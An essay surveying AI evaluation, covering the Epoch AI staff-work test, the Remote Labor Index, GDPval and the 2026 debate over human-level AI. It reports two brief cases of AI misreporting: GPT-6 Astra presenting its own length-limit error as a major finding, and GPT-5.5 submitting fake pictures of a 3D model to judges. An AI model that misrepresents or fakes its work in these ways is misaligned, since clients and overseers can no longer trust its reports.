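An average across skills can hide the same kind of problem. Suppose a person scores 75%, 70% and 65% on three skills, while a model scores 100%, 100% and 10%. Both average 70%. If a job requires all three skills, and success at one doesn't affect success at the others, the person completes it 34% of the time and the model only 10%. If the job requires only the first two, the person completes it 53% of the time and the model always does.

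Burden would rather measure the abilities behind a score. For a system that solves mazes, an evaluator might report the largest maze it can reliably solve. The share of mazes it solves is less informative because it depends on how many easy mazes the test contains. Reporting the largest maze works well if larger mazes are harder for the system. A system that solves some large mazes but fails some small ones would need a more detailed description.

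Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work, including coding, graphic design and planning research, shows how an average score can be misleading. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe using the standards they would apply to an employee, broken down into separate requirements. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

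The requirements a model fails to meet can be the most important ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. A report like that could meet most of the requirements for format, code and analysis and still be useless until someone noticed the mistake.

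The 65% also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI had removed from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing it makes sense if the test is for tracking what models can't yet do, but it makes the average a poor estimate of how much of the organisation's work they can do. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

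The gaps in current models can be hard to describe. Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, uses "jagged" for a model that does expert work in some areas and falls well behind people in others. Mollick thinks this unevenness is no longer mainly a matter of simple errors or made-up facts. If he is right, a short list of known weaknesses will be less help in deciding which work to give a model.

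### Paid work as the standard

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals on paid jobs instead of exams. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, ranging from architecture and video animation to data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and a professional's finished product. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

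An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Human judges then compare this with the professional's work and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall.

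Three judges assess each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that get the second or third verdict.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. Some failures were basic. One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of the 8 minutes specified in the brief, and others sent files that wouldn't open. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the leaderboard for November 10, 2026, at 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

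With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.2 is roughly 35% to 48%, so chance can't explain its lead or the rise since 2025. But the testing setup also changed. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, agents by then had 24 hours per project and worked with a second agent that played a demanding client. The second agent opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for correction. Claude Fable 5, which led at that point with 16.1%, could spend up to $150 per project because it cost more to run, while its competitors could spend $50. The scores therefore compare whole systems with different budgets.

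The automation rate gives every project equal weight, whatever its value. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those projects made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both completed 2.1%, but the projects Sonnet completed were worth about 50% more.

### What 41.3% leaves out

The index covers only some kinds of remote work, so an automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories and ended up with projects in 23. They excluded jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that require a team, such as project management. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions probably help the models. Excluding back-end programming, which judges couldn't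 easily assess in a web browser, may not, because models are often good at programming.

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that it is 41.3% of the way to matching a freelancer, because a second freelancer might not score 100%. The human standard for each project is one piece of work by one professional, and Mazeika and colleagues don't report how a second professional would do with the same brief. Suppose two equally good freelancers did every project, and each did clearly better work than the other on 30% of them, with the rest about equal. If the first freelancer's work were the standard, the second would have an automation rate of 70%. If that were typical, human level on this index would be 70%. The freelancers also supplied samples of their own past work and probably chose good ones, so the standard may be higher than their usual work.

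The judges' reliability is also uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025. But almost all the work was bad, and two judges who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the AI's work improved, because judges would have to make finer distinctions. The 41.3% therefore depends on harder decisions than the 2.5%.

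The researchers also limited the judges' time, asking them in 2025 to spend no more than 20 minutes on each project. That is enough time to assess a logo, but a mistake in a building plan might be noticed only when someone tries to build from it. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model. 新智元 reports that the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, also tried AI judges. The AI judges ranked the models about right but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold.

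Here too, the average doesn't show how much performance varies between tasks. Welingelichte Kringen reports that AI does best at producing sound effects, logos and reports, and at finding and organising data. It has the most trouble when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. In programming, the tasks that take people longest also tend to be hardest for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold on the index. So a client can't safely assume that a model that has managed a twenty-hour job will manage a two-hour one.

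### Comparing work without a theory of intelligence

Many of these problems come from treating a score as a sign of some hidden ability. One reply is that people often don't need to infer an ability from the score. Scale AI says it chose freelance projects because they are self-contained and come with a clear brief and a price. Someone who needs a logo cares whether the logo is good, not whether the model reasoned like a designer, remembered thousands of other logos or used a method no person would think of.

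This is a good reply when the job is defined. Measurement invariance matters when an evaluator infers an ability from a score, but here the judges assess the work itself. A client can decide that a model is good enough for sound effects without deciding what intelligence is.

Even so, the client still has to predict how the model will do on the next job. Burden argues that this is the main purpose of evaluation. The prediction is most reliable when the next job closely resembles those in the test, so success rates for each kind of work are more useful than the overall rate of 41.3%.

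The result also depends on how the evaluator defines a job. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, came out in autumn 2025, shortly before the Remote Labor Index. It has tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the results without knowing which ones came from a model. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching people in nearly all sectors. GPT-5 was usually better than people at software development. Yet GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the projects in the index. The results are compatible because GDPval's tasks gave the model all the context in one prompt, while the index had complete projects, often with video, sound or 3D design. Both tests compared AI with professionals on realistic work, but they gave very different impressions of how close AI was to replacing those professionals.

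Mazeika and colleagues go beyond the practical reply and argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having merely adapted to the test, would probably have many of the same general mental skills as people, and so could learn new jobs as they appeared. That may be true, but they are again inferring ability from performance. A person who can design a house from a brief can usually also ask the client what an unclear sentence means, but the index doesn't test whether a model that produces an equally good design can do the same.

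## The dispute over whether models have reached human level

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego made this kind of inference about intelligence as a whole. Their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), argued that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar claim earlier, comparing a previous generation of models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The *Nature* commentary drew replies in the journal and from many philosophers, and these show where the two sides disagree.

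### The argument from behaviour

The argument has five steps:

1. People have general intelligence, although nobody is good at everything.
2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without examining their brains.
3. The same behaviour should count as evidence when a machine produces it.
4. Current models provide stronger evidence of this kind than we ask of any individual person.
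5. General intelligence is the best explanation of that evidence, so the models have it.

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It must cover many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and perform well in each. They set no exact threshold because people can recognise clear cases without one, for example that a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator, which only does arithmetic, doesn't.

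Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes the three tiers into which Chen and colleagues sort the evidence. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had already reached the expert tier, and that requiring the superhuman tier would exclude nearly all humans.

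An inference to the best explanation is strong only if the rival explanations are weak. Most of the critics either offer a rival explanation of what models do or reject the definition of human-level intelligence.

### What intelligence might also require

Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form their own goals and usually act only when a user gives them a task, but argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked.

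Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, considers this much too hasty. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* supports this view by arguing that in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so a system that can't decide what is worth doing leaves the most important step to its user.

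Another contributor there gives the best reply, saying that companies could build models that set their own goals but choose not to because such models would be unpredictable. ARC-AGI-3 has since provided some relevant evidence, because a model has to work out the aim of each game. But Conner asks for more than discovering a goal that a game designer chose.

Chen and colleagues regard the requirement that an intelligent system have a body as a human-centred bias. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They also note that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

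Daniel Story objects that they themselves used humans as the standard. If general intelligence means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, then the alien may be intelligent but doesn't have general intelligence as they defined it.

They could answer that humans set the level of ability, not the exact list of tasks, and that "almost all" allows exceptions. That is reasonable, but the choice of exceptions can decide the result. Suppose a model succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks, and 15 of its 20 failures involve movement. Leaving out those 15 tasks raises its success rate from 80% to 94%. Excluding them therefore needs a reason other than the model's failure. Hawking's case provides a reason to exclude movement, because that reason applies to people too.

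Conner also thinks that people who say intelligence requires a body mostly care about whether a system can adapt to feedback from its surroundings. Hawking could do that. A model that runs code, reads the error message and tries again can do it to some extent, so this version of the objection can be tested.

One reply to the objection that models learn inefficiently is that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi answers that the gap between a child and a language model is far larger, and suggests that the child recognises a pattern while the model depends on sheer quantity of data.

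The chess example is right if intelligence means how well someone can perform, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. According to R&D World, GPT-6 Astra with the provider adapter used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models therefore no longer always need more practice than people to master something new, although the comparison leaves out their earlier training.

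### Benchmarks and flexibility

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the evidence that models have reached AGI is not strong enough. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the definition to good results on known tests. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers increasingly train on them or on similar material. They cite a study of medical models that stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the test. A model that answers accurately without the information a doctor would need has probably found a shortcut.

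They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could do the same with new ones, but this doesn't show that pigeons can reason abstractly. Their main example with language models is a study in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models gave confident ratings even when the evidence was thin, while people often withheld judgement.

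In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro uses the same study against them. He reports that the models agreed with expert ratings between 85% and 97% of the time, while the human participants, who weren't experts, did no better than chance. Yet the researchers described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge and the people's failure as a different method. His reply is strong on accuracy but weaker on confidence, because a system that is usually right can still be bad at noticing when it lacks the evidence to judge.

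They criticise definitions based on behaviour, yet they cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which is based on behaviour, as one of the original standards for AGI. Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on the rewards an agent earns, so two agents that always act alike get the same score, however differently they work inside. The definition therefore supports the demand for flexibility but not the demand to look at mechanisms.

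Their economic evidence has held up less well. They cite 2023 analyses that found AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, and an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The estimate is a forecast, and slow adoption could limit productivity growth even if models were very capable. Chen and colleagues would add that profitability is a possible result of intelligence and not part of its definition.

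Later evidence supports each side on a different point. Near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't adapt to anything new. The claim that AI solves only obscure problems is also hard to defend now that an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though a famous problem can still be solved with known techniques. Quattrociocchi and colleagues still have a good case on reliability, since the best agent on the Remote Labor Index fails on most projects and no model has met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

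### The look-up table

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, makes a more basic objection at Daily Nous. In principle, a large enough look-up table could handle any task that involves typing. The table would list every possible conversation up to some length, with a good reply to each, and the machine would only have to find the right entry. Nobody would call the machine intelligent, although the people who wrote the replies would have been intelligent.

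Nobody could build such a table, because if each of the 100 words in a short conversation could sensibly be any of ten, it would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Gilestro concludes that any real system able to pass a demanding test must be doing something more interesting than looking up answers. His example is Llama 3.1 70B, which takes up about 140 gigabytes but learned from at least 4 to 15 terabytes of text. A model 30 to 100 times smaller than its training data can't have stored all of it, so it must have picked up regularities. He accepts that it may still have memorised particular benchmark items, and that file-compression programs also exploit regularities without understanding anything.

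Maudlin replies that the size of the table doesn't matter, because the example shows that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence. He is right, and this rules out any definition of intelligence based on output alone. He then says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce good output without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The table example also doesn't rule out inferring intelligence as the best explanation for good output, since evidence can make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it.

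His stronger point is that such an inference has to use all the relevant information, including how the system was built. A glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but not for someone who knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. Greater suspicion of a machine is therefore not necessarily bias. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the test = odds before × P(pass | able) / P(pass | not able)

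Suppose a test-taker is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and anyone with the ability has a 90% chance of passing. If a person without the ability would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability that they have it to about 95%. If a model without the ability would pass 50% of the time, because it may have seen the answers, a pass raises the probability to only about 64%. If new questions cut that 50% to 10%, a pass would raise the probability that the model has the ability to 90%.

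Gilestro also favours a Bayesian approach and agrees that how a system was built is evidence, but disagrees about how much it should count once other evidence accumulates. He imagines the same model being found inside an alien probe, with identical behaviour and internal workings but no known history, and suspects that many sceptics would then think it more likely to be intelligent. Maudlin more or less accepts this about aliens, since they would presumably have evolved as we did.

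In *AI and the human mind*, a second reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the behaviour of language models has a rival explanation that human behaviour lacks. We know how the models work because engineers designed them to predict tokens, and he considers this mechanism enough to explain what they do. To establish AGI, in his view, someone would have to show that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

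By that standard, people might lose their intelligence once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Gilestro notes that, at the level of cells, the brain only passes on electrical and chemical signals, yet nobody concludes that people can't reason. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that calling models "just next-token predictors" doesn't by itself show that they lack cognition. Training rewards prediction, but the formula for that reward doesn't show what computation the training produced.

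Researchers have to find out by experiment whether models only retrieve stored answers. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model was never shown a board, but they could read the position of the pieces from its internal values. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a July review (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), describes artificial neurons that respond to specific concepts and circuits that carry out reasoning in several steps. This is good evidence that models do more than retrieve answers. A sceptic can still say that tracking the board helps predict moves but doesn't amount to understanding, and Gilestro calls that a fair reading.

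Some critics think no experiment of this kind could matter. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) rejects looking for the best explanation at all. He says nobody asks whether real magic best explains a conjuror's act, because we know the conjuror's methods can only imitate magic. He thinks computers, likewise, can only imitate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He also calls the definition in the commentary circular, because a "cognitive" task usually means one that requires intelligence.

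In the formula, the ratio would always be 1 if real intelligence made no difference to a system's behaviour or internal workings, so no result could change anyone's mind. Gilestro thinks such a property explains nothing and only protects a conclusion already reached. But he defines intelligence from the start as the flexible achievement of goals in many environments, so his own conclusion also depends heavily on a definition. Feser would presumably accept every experimental result and call the model a better imitation.

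### Whether intelligence is one thing

Other critics think the question is badly posed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. It becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens, but there is no correct way to weigh one goal against another. If one formula put a system's intelligence at 3.56, another equally plausible formula would give a very different number. On this view, "human-level" is not a point on a scale that a system must pass as it improves.

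Bizarre mistakes don't show that a model lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. High IQ scores don't show that a model has broad ability either, so neither kind of evidence settles the dispute.

*Turing cycles*, a blog post on the commentary, calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities and concludes that models have reached it in one sense but not in another. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, question whether even human intelligence is general. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object to comparing AI with individuals at all, because they see human intelligence as social and collective.

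The best reply is that a vague concept can still have clear cases. Some people are certainly bald, even though no exact number of hairs marks the boundary. Chen and colleagues need only enough breadth and depth, not a single scale. They acknowledge the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

That reply works only if models are a clear case, but their uneven abilities make them look like a borderline one. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's September results for GPT-6 Astra, which include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on a test of automation. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty, but few people would have a profile like that.

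### Facts, contamination and words

A disagreement over whether a model has reached human level is about facts if better tests could settle it, and about contamination if it would end once both sides knew what was in the model's training data. If neither would settle it, the two sides disagree about what "human-level" means.

| Disagreement | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can models cope with unfamiliar situations? | Fact | New tasks, chosen in advance, that people also attempt |
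| Can they do whole jobs reliably? | Fact | Comparing finished work with that of professionals |
| Do their exam results reflect ability? | Contamination | Access to the training data, or new questions |
| Do they do more than retrieve stored text? | Fact | Experiments on their internal workings |
| Does it count as intelligence if a machine does it? | Word | Agreement on a definition |
| Does intelligence require goals, a body or fast learning? | Word | Agreement on a definition |
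| Is "human-level" a single standard? | Mostly word | Evidence on which abilities go together could help |

Some disputes are partly about facts and partly about what to call them. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher, says that language models decide cases more like law students than judges. Judges' written opinions leave out the policy views and political preferences that sometimes influence their decisions, so a model trained on the opinions never learns about these. One of his readers asks whether this is a lack of intelligence or just ignorance. Researchers could test whether a model with better information would decide as judges do, but the result wouldn't settle what to call the earlier failure.

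The factual disputes are easier to resolve if critics say beforehand what would change their minds. Gilestro asks for a measurable criterion that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the *Nature* reply, had already done part of this with Miles Brundage. They listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Such a list is a fair test of human-level intelligence only if ordinary people could pass it too.

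Contamination matters most for the expert tier. PhD-level questions can leak into training data, as GPQA's did with Soofi S. Olympiad problems are new each year, so a model can't copy the answers, but it may have trained extensively on similar problems. Gilestro accepts contamination as a reason to check a particular result, but not to dismiss every result regardless of the precautions taken, since human mathematicians also learn from problems they have seen.

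The Turing-test tier has no answer key to leak, but it has a related weakness. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that developers build language models to produce the outward signs of thought, so treating those signs as proof of thought is circular. This is a good objection to judging a model by how human it sounds. It is much weaker when the result can be checked independently, and Salvaggio himself says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

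Many public claims can't be sorted this way because they don't include a definition. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society found that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It also warned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI attributed to a stronger internal model. Chen and colleagues compare models with individual people, and on that comparison each model should get credit only for what it can do itself.
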